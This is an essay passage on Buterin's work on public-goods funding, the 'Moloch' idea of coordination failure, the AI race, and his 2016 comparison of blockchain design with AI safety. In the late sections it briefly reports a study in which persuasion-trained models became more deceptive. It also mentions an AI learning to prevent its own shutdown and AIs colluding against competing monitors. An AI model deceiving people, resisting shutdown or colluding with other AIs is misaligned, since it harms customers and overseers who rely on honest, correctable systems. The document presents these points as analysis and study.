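Some critics thought this was far too much money for tweeting. Buterin replied that dozens of people had backed the account with their own money, but he saw a flaw in the process. Donors could support a project but not oppose one, so the result might reflect the enthusiasm of a few fans rather than the average opinion. Stock markets have a similar problem when investors can't bet against a share. Someone who runs a Twitter account also advertises it just by tweeting, while programmers have to stop work to campaign. Weyl had argued that fame gives no such advantage in quadratic voting, because it attracts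 votes against as well as for, but that holds only if people can vote against.

Other critics asked whether the tweets were a public good. Arguing for Ethereum over Bitcoin may help only Ethereum's users, much as people paid to defend a government online may help only that government. The formula itself did not favor Ethereum. It sent $24 of Ethereum organizations' money to a promoter of Ethereum Classic, the network that had rejected the DAO fork.

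Buterin suggested two remedies. One was to screen out bad projects separately, through a vote of ether holders or an appointed board. The other was to let donors make negative contributions, whose square roots count against a project. He set out the mathematics the next day in *Negative votes in quadratic funding* (Buterin, 2020). If 100 people give $1 to a project and one person gives $1 against it, the formula yields (100 − 1)², or $9,801, instead of $10,000. The $199 difference goes to other projects.

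Opponents could already object to a project by supporting its rivals, but this takes many more tokens than voting against it. In a quadratic vote among five candidates, setting one candidate back by one vote takes one token if negative votes are allowed, but four if the voter has to give a vote to each of the others. Buterin saw no mathematical reason to put critics at this disadvantage. He acknowledged the common worry that negative votes would create "bad vibes", and another forum user pointed to research showing that people give bad news more weight than good.

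Gitcoin tried negative contributions in round 5 that spring. HackerNoon's *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020), another of Buterin's reviews, records that very few donors used them and that they barely affected the results. The opposition was much more noticeable, with some people disliking the feature so much that they donated to every project that had received a negative contribution.

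### From penalties to defenses

Buterin returned to the episode in his 2023 essay on techno-optimism, writing that a fully neutral quadratic funding system would, in the extreme, fund both sides of a war. If each army has 100 supporters who give $1, each gets $10,000, and the public has paid for two forces that cancel each other out. Negative contributions would prevent this waste, because if every supporter also gave $1 against the other army, both would get nothing. But with 120 supporters on one side and 80 on the other, the first army would get (120 − 80)², or $1,600, and the second nothing, which would let the majority arm itself against the minority at public expense.

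Buterin's argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Groups find it harder to agree on punishments than on rewards, and are more likely to go badly wrong when they punish.
2. If a harm is tolerable, such as an offensive opinion, putting up with it is often better than trying to agree on whom to punish.
3. If a harm is intolerable, technology that blocks it can reduce the need to punish anyone.
4. Such technology is therefore extremely valuable wherever people can build it.

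Round 5 is weak evidence that groups punish badly, because too few donors used negative contributions to show much about how fairly a group would use them. The low numbers may not reflect a distaste for penalties, since another new feature, recurring donations, was also rarely used, accounting for only 120 of more than 8,000 contributions. People did dislike having the option of negative contributions, but many opponents told Buterin they would mind less if nobody could see them, so they may have been objecting to public quarrels.

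In the 2020 review, Buterin wrote that there would have to be some way of filtering out bad projects in the long run, and that any such filter would risk the same hostility. He thought funders would have to solve this problem, but three years later he used the same episode to explain why it is often better to avoid it.

Better evidence on punishment exists elsewhere, but it is mixed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Buterin cites in his round 4 review, found that the users of long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems usually punish rule-breakers themselves, starting with small penalties. In laboratory experiments published in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people contributed more to a common pot when they could pay to fine free riders. But when Gächter and two colleagues ran similar experiments in 16 cities, players in some cities often fined the people who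 had contributed most. The Montreal Protocol, one of Buterin's own examples of success, worked by restricting harmful chemicals, and it also limited trade in them with countries that stayed out.

The fisheries Ostrom studied and the Montreal Protocol had clear rules that people agreed on in advance, whereas in round 5 any donor could penalize any project for any reason. It would be fairer to conclude that groups punish badly when they have no agreed rules. Buterin probably had this in mind when he gave mob justice as the standard example.

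Buterin's case for toleration is strongest where people disagree about whether something is harmful at all, as with most offensive speech. It doesn't help with a factory that poisons a river, and he accepts that toleration is sometimes unrealistic.

A vaccine works even if nobody can tell who released the virus, so the case for defenses doesn't depend on Gitcoin. Buterin adds that faster vaccines would reduce the pressure to go after people who spread a disease, and that more secure computers would reduce the need to chase every hacker. He also admits that defense has limits, because nobody wants to live in a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

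Building defenses still requires judging harms, because somebody has to decide which projects count as defensive. A neutral formula would match donations to a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous as readily as donations to one that makes vaccines. D/acc can avoid voting on who is to blame after an attack, but its funders have to reject some projects.

### Two charges against public-goods funding

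In 2025 Buterin observed that the leading projects in most of d/acc's fields, including vaccines and medical hardware, are proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less, because outsiders can't inspect the work. It also encourages companies to focus on beating each other instead of finishing protective technology in time. Open projects could avoid both problems, but some can't support themselves through sales.

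One of two criticisms of public-goods funding that Buterin takes seriously is that governments have long used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed central planning. He replies that credibly neutral, decentralized mechanisms such as quadratic funding don't put an elite in charge. In practice Gitcoin, which uses quadratic funding, had to compromise. After round 4 it barred projects from rewarding their donors with money or products, and Buterin conceded that enforcing this rule made Gitcoin something of a central arbiter.

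He concedes more to the other criticism, that the money goes to whatever sounds good and to insiders who know how to play the social game. Quadratic funding can become a popularity contest in which developers spend a lot of effort campaigning, and users rarely notice the obscure software that their favorite applications depend on. Gitcoin's later results support this. In its twenty-fourth round, in October 2025, Gitcoin found that money for infrastructure tended to go to analytics and other visible tools, and that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers".

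Vaccine research might suffer even more, since donors are poor judges of it. Round 5 included a public-health category because of Covid, and according to Gitcoin's archive, the round's two highest-earning projects were one for crisis aid in Kenya and one for open-source ventilators and masks. Buterin warned at the time that Ethereum users understood Ethereum's needs but were not medical experts, and that quadratic funding would probably work less well for medicine.

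### Paying for results

Retroactive funding relies on fewer and better-informed judges. The idea is that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, began using it in 2021. Selected members, known as badge holders or citizens, reviewed finished work and voted on how much to reward it. In early 2024 Optimism divided 30 million of its tokens among 501 projects. In theory, investors could fund a project in advance and share the reward if it succeeded.

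Buterin thinks this makes funding less of a popularity contest but makes personal ties to the judges more valuable. Optimism kept changing its process. In *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections*, one voter recalls that organizers of the fifth round separated expert voters from non-experts and told the experts not to talk to the others. Later, in *Retro Funding S7*, cerv1.eth described a round in which citizens voted on formulas for measuring a project's success instead of on the projects. This makes it harder to favor a friend, but a formula can reward only what someone has measured.

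Retroactive funding can't punish anyone, and *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* lists this gap among the open research questions. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $3 million of harm, so that on average it costs society $1 million. If funders pay $100,000 for success and nothing for failure, its developers can still expect to make $50,000. This problem matters more for d/acc than for most software, because some research on viruses could plausibly have odds like these.

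Deep funding is Buterin's own attempt to deal with both popularity and favoritism. It has three main steps.

1. **Map the dependencies.** The organizers record which projects rely on which others. If a wallet earns $1,000, 40 percent of the credit belongs to the software it relies on, and half of that belongs to one small library, the library gets $200 even if the wallet's users have never heard of it.
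2. **Ask jurors small questions.** Each juror gets a random selection of comparisons, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a third project, and by how much. Buterin cites a famous study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He expects comparisons to produce more sensible answers.
3. **Let AI models fill in the rest.** Anyone can submit a model that estimates every share. The mechanism then finds the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. If one model splits the credit 70–30, another splits it 50–50 and jurors say 60–40, equal weight on the two models fits perfectly.

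Jurors answer only a few questions, so they can spend longer on each. An insider also has less to gain from befriending a juror who may never see the relevant comparison. But the models are judged by how closely they match the jury's answers, so they will reproduce any prejudice that most jurors share.

Gitcoin has tested parts of this approach. In its twenty-third round, data scientists had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million in grants would be divided, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. Buterin said he would like to see a version with prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome. In the twenty-fourth round, Gitcoin used such markets to help distribute $350,000 among developer tools. Comparing every pair of the 98 eligible projects would have taken 4,753 judgments, but 50 evaluators made only about 500, which shows that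 the method can cover many projects with little expert attention. It is harder to establish whether the right projects got the money, because nobody has an independent measure of what each one was worth.

### Where the money stands in 2026

Quadratic funding grew quickly at first. Gitcoin reported that its ninth round, in 2021, attracted more than 12,000 contributors and raised almost $1.9 million, including matching funds. By round 15, the platform had directed $72 million to open-source software and other public goods.

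Round 24 distributed about $1.8 million by six methods, and outside partners supplied 35 percent of it. But its two main quadratic rounds collected only $36,657 from about 1,286 donors, while donors gave more than $1.3 million in round 9. The matching pools for the two quadratic rounds totaled $300,000, so nearly all of the money came from institutions.

Owocki wrote in July 2026 that the market for public-goods funding tools had "completely evaporated" as the price of ether stagnated and investors turned to AI. He also blames years of infighting and a period when Gitcoin spent $1.2 million a month. Gitcoin still had more than $20 million at the end of 2025, and other platforms, such as Giveth and Octant, still run quadratic rounds or similar schemes. Gitcoin is turning to local projects, and notes from its *Transition Stewards Meetings* describe a proposed platform to draw people away from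 online networks and into their own communities.

Optimism has cut back further. In its *Guide to Season 9*, the Optimism Foundation paused retroactive funding and ended community-led grants, saying they no longer fit its business or governance strategy. It has also paused the Citizens' House, whose members voted on the rewards. Replies to *Governance Update #12* mention declining participation as one reason.

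None of this refutes the mathematics of quadratic funding, which specifies how to divide a matching fund but not where the money comes from. Gitcoin's token holders have approved a pilot of one possible source, described in *[Proposal] Gitcoin × Octant Yield-Powered Matching Pilot*, that would invest part of the matching fund and give away only the returns. At a 4 percent return, Gitcoin would have to invest $7.5 million to produce $300,000 of matching a year.

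For vaccines, d/acc has relied on more traditional philanthropy. Balvi, a fund that grew out of Shiba Inu coins Buterin received in 2021, pays for open-source vaccines, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics. A donor's fund can move quickly and hire experts, but it depends on the judgment of a few people, which quadratic funding was meant to avoid. Ethereum's users cannot replace it soon, because the developers who maintain the network are themselves short of money. *ETH Needs $30M For Core Developers* (Mathew, 2026) reports that Trent Van Epps, formerly of the Ethereum Foundation, warned in June 2026 of a $20 million shortfall in funding for Ethereum.

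## Coordination failure and the figure of Moloch

Every company that builds on Ethereum needs someone to maintain the network, but each would rather someone else paid. Ethereum's users often blame problems like this on Moloch, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the name its modern meaning in "Meditations on Moloch", a July 2014 essay on his blog. He borrowed the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to describe situations in which competition makes everyone sacrifice something they all value.

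### From two prisoners to a thousand fish farms

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. The police hold two burglars, Alice and Bob, in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The table gives the years each would spend in prison.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 10, Bob 0 |
| Alice testifies | Alice 0, Bob 10 | Alice 5, Bob 5 |

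Whatever Bob does, Alice serves less time if she testifies. The same goes for Bob, so they both testify and serve five years, when silence would have cost them one year each. (Some theorists think computer programs that could read each other's code might escape through "superrational" agreements, but burglars can't.)

Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps and gives fourteen examples. In one, which *Meditations* repeats from an older essay of his, a thousand fish farms share a lake. A farm in clean water earns $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. With a thousand polluters, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then an owner named Steve switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. They notice and start to copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve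 earns only $600, but he would lose another $299 by switching his filter back on. The slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* quote the figures from this example.

Another example shows that coordination can fail without anyone making a selfish calculation. Rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. After enough generations, no rats make art, even if they all still like it.

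Alexander's main addition to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each burglar chooses only once, is that the sacrifices repeat. In his traps, someone finds a way to give up a value for an advantage, and rivals either match it or disappear. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, without the value, and then someone finds another value to trade away. He thinks four things slow this down: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to erode the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably well until it can buy a robot that picks coffee.

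### Alexander's gardener

That leaves coordination, such as a government ordering every fish farm to run its filter and punishing Steve. But politicians compete for office and countries compete with one another, so governments fall into traps too. Alexander concludes that the only lasting escape is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He means a superintelligent AI powerful enough to have no rivals. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave him the idea that one AI could get that far ahead. Alexander also warns that perfect coordination by one ruler risks producing a Stalin.

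Alexander's argument for the gardener depends on smaller remedies failing. The blog Nintil objects that he assumes people are completely selfish, and that some of the traps he describes would disappear if people were only 95 percent selfish or could bind themselves by contract.

Slight concern for the neighbors wouldn't be enough to keep the lake clean. If Steve values each dollar his neighbors lose at five cents, the harm he does to 999 of them counts for about $50, and he still gains $299 by switching off his filter. A contract that takes effect only when all thousand owners have signed works much better, because each owner is then choosing between $700 and nothing. A smaller group can also benefit. If *k* farms filter, each of them earns *k* − 300 dollars, which is better than nothing once *k* reaches 301. But each farm outside the contract earns *k* dollars, so every owner would rather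 let others sign.

Nintil is therefore right that people can escape some coordination traps by ordinary means such as contracts. Escaping the larger ones this way depends on whether anyone can enforce the contract, which is much harder between countries than between fish farmers.

### How crypto adopted the word

The essay found unlikely admirers among crypto users, who accepted Alexander's diagnosis of coordination failure but mostly ignored his warning that people were replacing human dealings with mechanisms nobody could coordinate even in principle. He predicted that after enough accidents with bioweapons or nuclear weapons, civilization would regret having "untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling products".

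In February 2019 Ameen Soleimani, who later co-wrote a paper on privacy pools with Buterin, launched MolochDAO to pay for work on Ethereum. Members pooled their ether and voted on grants. A member who disliked a grant could "ragequit", or leave with their share of the remaining money before the grant went out. Members who had voted for the grant had to stay until it was paid. The right to ragequit made it safer to join, because a majority couldn't spend the money of members who left in time.

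Buterin and Joseph Lubin, another of Ethereum's founders, each gave 1,000 ether that spring. So Buterin had backed a project named after Alexander's idea more than four years before he proposed d/acc. This is a documented link between him and the idea, but it doesn't show that he accepted it.

Kevin Owocki made the fight against Moloch part of Gitcoin's public identity. In his 2022 book *GreenPilled*, he argued that crypto lets people write better incentives directly into money, with quadratic funding as a leading example. By then the word had narrowed, and Gitcoin mostly used it to mean that useful software went unfunded, a problem that a better funding formula could plausibly fix. Such a formula could hardly prevent what Alexander feared, which was that competition would eventually destroy everything people value.

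### Moloch and the AI race

The essay soon reached AI researchers. An early reply, *Moloch*, mentioned that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, might study the idea. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark went on Lex Fridman's podcast to discuss an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Moloch came up several times, according to ARKIMEDZ's *Understanding Moloch* (2023). The argument was that each company would like to be more careful but feared losing to one that wasn't.

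In 2025 two Stanford researchers, Batu El and James Zou, tested a small version of this in a paper called "Moloch's Bargain". They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. As with the rats, the process kept whatever won, and no one had to want the deception. (Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title through the paper's bibliography to Alexander and Ginsberg.)

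The companies' own behavior is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and called for companies and governments to slow AI development together. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

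Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up nearly half its lead. The benefit to everyone else looks tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. The incentives are roughly those of the lake, where running a filter costs its owner $300 and saves each neighbor $1.

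Anthropic is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that AI companies could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if they capped research on new capabilities at 15 percent of their computing power and let auditors check that they complied.

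The delay still counts against a strict version of Alexander's theory, which predicts that nobody will run a filter alone. Amodei's explanation is that good behavior attracts good staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

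Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc slowdowns weren't enough and that pacing had to be "predictable, verifiable" and industry-wide. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic, which had said that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is".

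### Coordination against other people

Coordination can benefit the people who coordinate at the expense of others. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is the best joint outcome for the two burglars, but not for the people they robbed. The police offer the deal because they want the burglars' cooperation to break down.

In his September 2020 essay "Coordination, Good and Bad", Buterin argues that more coordination isn't always an improvement. Everyone would be better off if everyone worked together than if nobody did, but he thinks the worst outcomes often come from partial coordination, in which some people cooperate against the rest. His examples include companies that fix prices, miners who attack a blockchain and citizens who sacrificed themselves for Nazi Germany. He calls undesired coordination of this kind collusion.

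Vote buying shows how cheap collusion can be. Suppose a policy would cost each of a thousand voters $100 and earn its backer $20,000. If each voter thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that their own vote will decide the matter, voting for the policy costs them $1 on average, so a $2 bribe is enough to buy their vote. The backer can buy 501 votes for $1,002 and pass a policy that costs the voters $100,000 in total.

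Majorities can be unstable even when nobody wastes any money. Buterin illustrates this with the majority game, in which any group of more than half the players can seize a fixed prize and split it. If three people are dividing $90, for example, any two of them can take all of it.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cat | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30 | $30 | $30 | – |
| First revolt | $45 | $45 | $0 | Ann and Ben |
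| Second revolt | $0 | $60 | $30 | Ben and Cat |
| Third revolt | $45 | $0 | $45 | Ann and Cat |

This can go on forever. In any division, at least one person has a positive amount, *x*. The other two have 90 − *x* between them, so they can vote to take the whole $90 and each gain *x*/2. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on the core, and in this game the core is empty.

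Buterin suggests that this helps to explain why no political system ever proves fully satisfactory. That seems a bit strong, since real majorities don't reshuffle everything each week. But this fits his larger point, which is that something outside the bare game has to hold coalitions back. MolochDAO's exit rule is one example. If Ann, Ben and Cat had each put in $30 and could withdraw it before a vote took effect, no two of them could take the third's money. (The rule wouldn't help if the $90 were a prize that none of them had contributed.)

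Laws against collusion are hard to enforce because collusion often looks innocent. If three independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10, and colluding sellers between $8 and $13, nobody can tell from a price of $8.75 whether the sellers colluded. An agreement among AI companies to slow down raises the same difficulty, because it could contain the same clauses whether it protects the public or the leader's position. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

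### Decentralization as an obstacle

People often defend decentralization as protection against breakdowns, because if one computer fails, the others keep running. Buterin thinks it also makes collusion difficult. He cites a photograph of a conference panel whose members controlled about 90 percent of Bitcoin's mining power. If breakdowns were the only concern, it wouldn't matter that the miners knew one another. The picture alarmed people because a blockchain's safety depends on its participants making separate decisions. *I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018) examines this assumption of Buterin's.

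Even miners who know one another and can agree to raise the network's capacity can find it difficult to organize a theft. Some may refuse to take part because an attack on the network is plainly wrong in a way that a routine upgrade isn't. Others may hold out for a larger share, or a miner's employee may expose the plan.

If they succeed anyway, the users can leave together. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network with its own blockchain, and cryptocurrency exchanges used their customers' coins to vote his allies into control. Steem's users copied the network under a new name, Hive, and left out most of the coins used to vote for the takeover.

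But spreading power widely can also make collusion cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker can bribe many small miners for much less than they would lose from a successful attack. Each miner barely affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, much like the voters who sold out for $2. Large miners have more to lose. So although decentralization makes it harder for conspirators to organize in person, it may make it easier for an attacker to buy their cooperation anonymously.

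A secret ballot protects against vote buying better than a large number of voters does. Voters can't prove how they voted, so a buyer can't tell whether they voted as agreed. Buterin mentions a system called MACI that uses cryptography to do the same online. It would let a funding round keep its many donors while making their support harder to buy.

### One cure for two diseases

People who want to defeat Moloch mainly propose a single overseer, better ways to make binding agreements, or barriers to harmful coalitions. The examples of the lake and the $90 show why they disagree.

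| Remedy | The polluted lake | Dividing $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Single overseer | Orders every farm to filter, and each earns $700 | Can impose equal shares or keep the $90 |
| Binding agreements | Let the owners commit to filtering | Let two people commit to robbing the third |
| Barriers to coalitions | Stop the owners from agreeing, so everyone earns nothing | Help equal shares to last |

Alexander's remedy is the only one that works in both columns, but only if the overseer is good, which is a lot to assume. Even an ordinary king faces competition, because he has to keep his generals and officials loyal. An overseer with no rivals would escape that pressure, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Buterin rejected this kind of solution in his December 2026 reply to Alexander.

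Which of the other two remedies is right depends on the problem. Buterin chooses between them by asking whether an agreement would harm people outside it. In the lake example, an agreement among the owners would harm no outsiders unless the owners also agreed to raise the price of fish.

### What d/acc keeps

D/acc keeps Scott Alexander's claim that competition alone can lead technology to outcomes nobody wants, but rejects his solution, a single all-powerful "gardener" that would protect human values. *My techno-optimism* uses the Montreal Protocol as an example of a middle course between unchecked competition and control by a single power.

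Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and gave up the chemicals it restricts without a world government forcing them to. Its trade limits put pressure on countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. The trade limits work like a boycott of fish from farms on the lake that don't filter their waste. If the boycott costs each of these farms $400 a month, Steve saves $299 by switching his filter off but loses $400 in sales, which leaves him $101 worse off.

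Ozone was a fairly easy case, though. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were on the way. American officials had estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting back would exceed the costs even if no other country joined. None of this is true of advanced AI, where the countries involved also disagree about how large the danger is.

Ethereum's users had a similar coordination problem on a smaller scale. The network's computers can run any of several programs, known as clients, that separate teams have written to the same rules. At one point more than 70 percent of validators used a single client, Prysm. Validators holding two thirds of the deposits can make a block final, so a bug in Prysm could have led its users to finalize a false ledger on their own. Most operators had sensibly chosen Prysm because it was widely used and well supported.

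Developers published each client's share and urged operators to switch, and Prysm's share fell below 45 percent. A bug in Prysm could still temporarily stop blocks from becoming final, because the other 55 percent also fall short of the two thirds required, but it could no longer finalize a false ledger. Ethereum's rules helped a little, because the penalty for contradictory signatures grows when many validators make the same mistake at once. The campaign only partly succeeded, because validators also need a second kind of client, and at the start of 2024 roughly four fifths of them still relied on one called Geth.

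Here people coordinated in order to depend less on one another's mistakes, which is close to what d/acc supporters want society to do. Defensive technology can sometimes remove the need to agree at all. Suppose someone invents a $300 filter that cleans the water flowing into a farm instead of the waste flowing out. Any owner who buys one earns $700 whatever Steve and the other neighbors do, so every owner has a selfish reason to buy it. Secure software and home air filters work partly like this. A pause in AI development doesn't, because a careful company gets little protection from its own restraint if a careless one carries on.

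### Does "coordination failure" explain anything?

People now use "coordination failure" to describe several different problems. Alexander uses it for situations where nobody is in charge, and Gitcoin uses it for a lack of funding. Buterin often worries that the wrong people are coordinating too well. If "Moloch" refers to all of these problems, attributing one of them to Moloch explains very little.

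The phrase explains something when its user can name the players, an outcome they would all prefer, and the obstacle in their way. The fish farms pass this test. All the owners prefer $700 to nothing, but none can trust the others to keep filtering. We can also predict from this that a binding contract should clean up the lake and that an appeal to the owners' consciences probably won't. Dividing the $90 fails the test because no split is better for all three people than equal shares. Their interests conflict, and better communication may only help two of them take the third's share.

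The AI race is partly a coordination failure and partly a disagreement about whether to slow down. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A treaty with good inspections could make a pause feasible, but he also thinks that AI's benefits are too great to forgo and that careful developers can build it safely. Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Amodei wants to slow down at all. He told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June call for a "global coordination mechanism" was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). An enforceable treaty would help if all the parties wanted the same slowdown and merely distrusted one another, but it wouldn't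 resolve their disagreement about how long making AI safe will take.

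## Buterin's contact with AI-risk thinkers before 2023

In September 1998, long before any company was racing to build AI, people on the Extropians mailing list argued for two weeks about how quickly it might overtake humans. The list had started in 1991. The Extropians were mostly libertarian technologists who wanted to extend human life and intelligence indefinitely. Some later helped create cryptocurrency, and others became well-known writers on the dangers of AI.

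### The Extropians

The 1998 debate was about the singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which minds greater than ours make further progress impossible for us to follow. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later received the first Bitcoin payment, thought that people might still predict some of what a superhuman mind would do, just as a butterfly knows to avoid people without understanding them (Finney, 1998, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). The economist Robin Hanson doubted that faster computers alone would cause an explosion of progress, because progress had already sped up enormously without human brains getting any faster. Hanson also replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who two years later founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and mentioned a scenario of Nick Bostrom's in which people upload their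 minds to computers.

Later accounts add other names. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, quotes Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Nick Szabo, Julian Assange and Wei Dai as well as Finney, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Satoshi Nakamoto cited Dai's 1998 proposal for digital money in the Bitcoin paper. A CCN article describes technical discussions of cryptography by Finney, Szabo and Dai, and a talk on smart contracts that Szabo gave at an Extropian conference in 2001. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the group was also interested in David Chaum's digital cash.

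Wikipedia's list omits Timothy May, but that doesn't settle whether he took part, because it also omits Anders Sandberg, who posted regularly and later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3*, writes that many cypherpunks of the 1990s were also Extropians. The best evidence may no longer exist, because the Extropian mailing list was originally for paying members and nobody archived the early years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified to learn this. The missing years include 1992, when the cypherpunk list began.

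Belonging to the same mailing list is weak evidence that two people influenced each other. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the original archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. That many authors make up about two million pairs, so even if each message had gone between a different pair, fewer than 7 percent of the pairs would have exchanged one. Finney and Hanson did argue with each other about superhuman intelligence, however. Dai later worked on both subjects, and in 2009 he proposed a decision theory that AI-safety researchers went on to study.

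Buterin was four years old in September 1998, so he could only have picked up the Extropians' ideas later. In his original design for Ethereum, he named small units of its currency after Extropian cryptographers: the wei, the szabo and the finney. The names honor their work on digital money, not anything they wrote about AI.

### The 2016 essay

On 4 July 2016, seventeen days after the theft from The DAO, Buterin (2016) argued in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* that people who design blockchains and people who worry about AI are trying to solve the same problem. ("Cryptoeconomics" is the design of rules and rewards that keep a blockchain's users honest, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) He wrote that both groups want to control something very smart with "a very simple and dumb system" that they can't easily change afterwards. In his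 comparison, AI safety involves agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics involves agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

Both groups struggle to specify what they want. An AI ordered to cure cancer might kill everyone, since that would also eliminate the disease. If its designers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had recently proposed a democracy run by software, which would adopt the policies that betting markets predicted would raise a chosen measure of welfare. Hanson had invented this form of government and called it futarchy. Buterin pointed out that the measure would have to track what people want, penalize existential risks, and be easy enough to calculate that nobody would dispute the result. The DAO had failed much like the AI in the cancer example, because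 its code for splitting the fund did something its programmers never intended.

Buterin also thought designers underrated slowness. The DAO's rules put a long delay on every action, and without it there would have been no time to consider rescuing the money. Some developers were adding human curators with enough power to stop an attack but not enough to carry out a serious one. He compared this to research on safe interruptibility, which is about letting people switch off an AI without the AI learning to prevent it.

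Buterin and AI-risk thinkers also shared an interest in formal verification, in which one computer program proves statements about another. Buterin thought nobody could prove a system "honest" in general, because human values are too complicated to write down. But a proof could show that a certain kind of action can't happen in less than seven days, or can't happen for 48 hours after the curators flip a switch. Similar proofs might rule out simple bugs in an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior.

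Buterin thought crypto developers could borrow the idea of superrational agreements from AI researchers. Suppose the two burglars in the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob, are programs that can read each other's code, and each has the rule "stay silent if the other program is identical, and otherwise testify". If they are identical, both stay silent and serve one year each. If Bob's programmer rewrites him to always testify, the programs no longer match, so Alice testifies too and Bob serves five years instead of one. A DAO can make this kind of commitment because its code is public.

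Buterin took a more ambitious version, the "values handshake", from a short story by Scott Alexander. In a values handshake, two agents agree to pursue the average of their goals. Buterin had therefore read Alexander by 2016, nearly three years before he gave money to MolochDAO.

Buterin thought decentralization itself was crypto's biggest lesson. If separate teams build the same thing, they are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

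### When the agent is smarter than its guards

Buterin acknowledged in the essay that the two problems differ. Three years later, when Wiblin and Harris (2019) brought up the analogy in *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods*, he called the AI problem harder because an AI project may have to deal with just one agent, rather than the many that a blockchain deals with, and because events could move much faster and be more difficult to stop.

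One of a blockchain designer's best tools is a simple rule that can produce smart results by setting smart participants against each other, for instance by rewarding anyone who exposes a cheat. Buterin noted that some AI-safety research also relies on competing systems. That could work with several AIs if they don't collude, but not with a single AI, because it has no rivals to report it.

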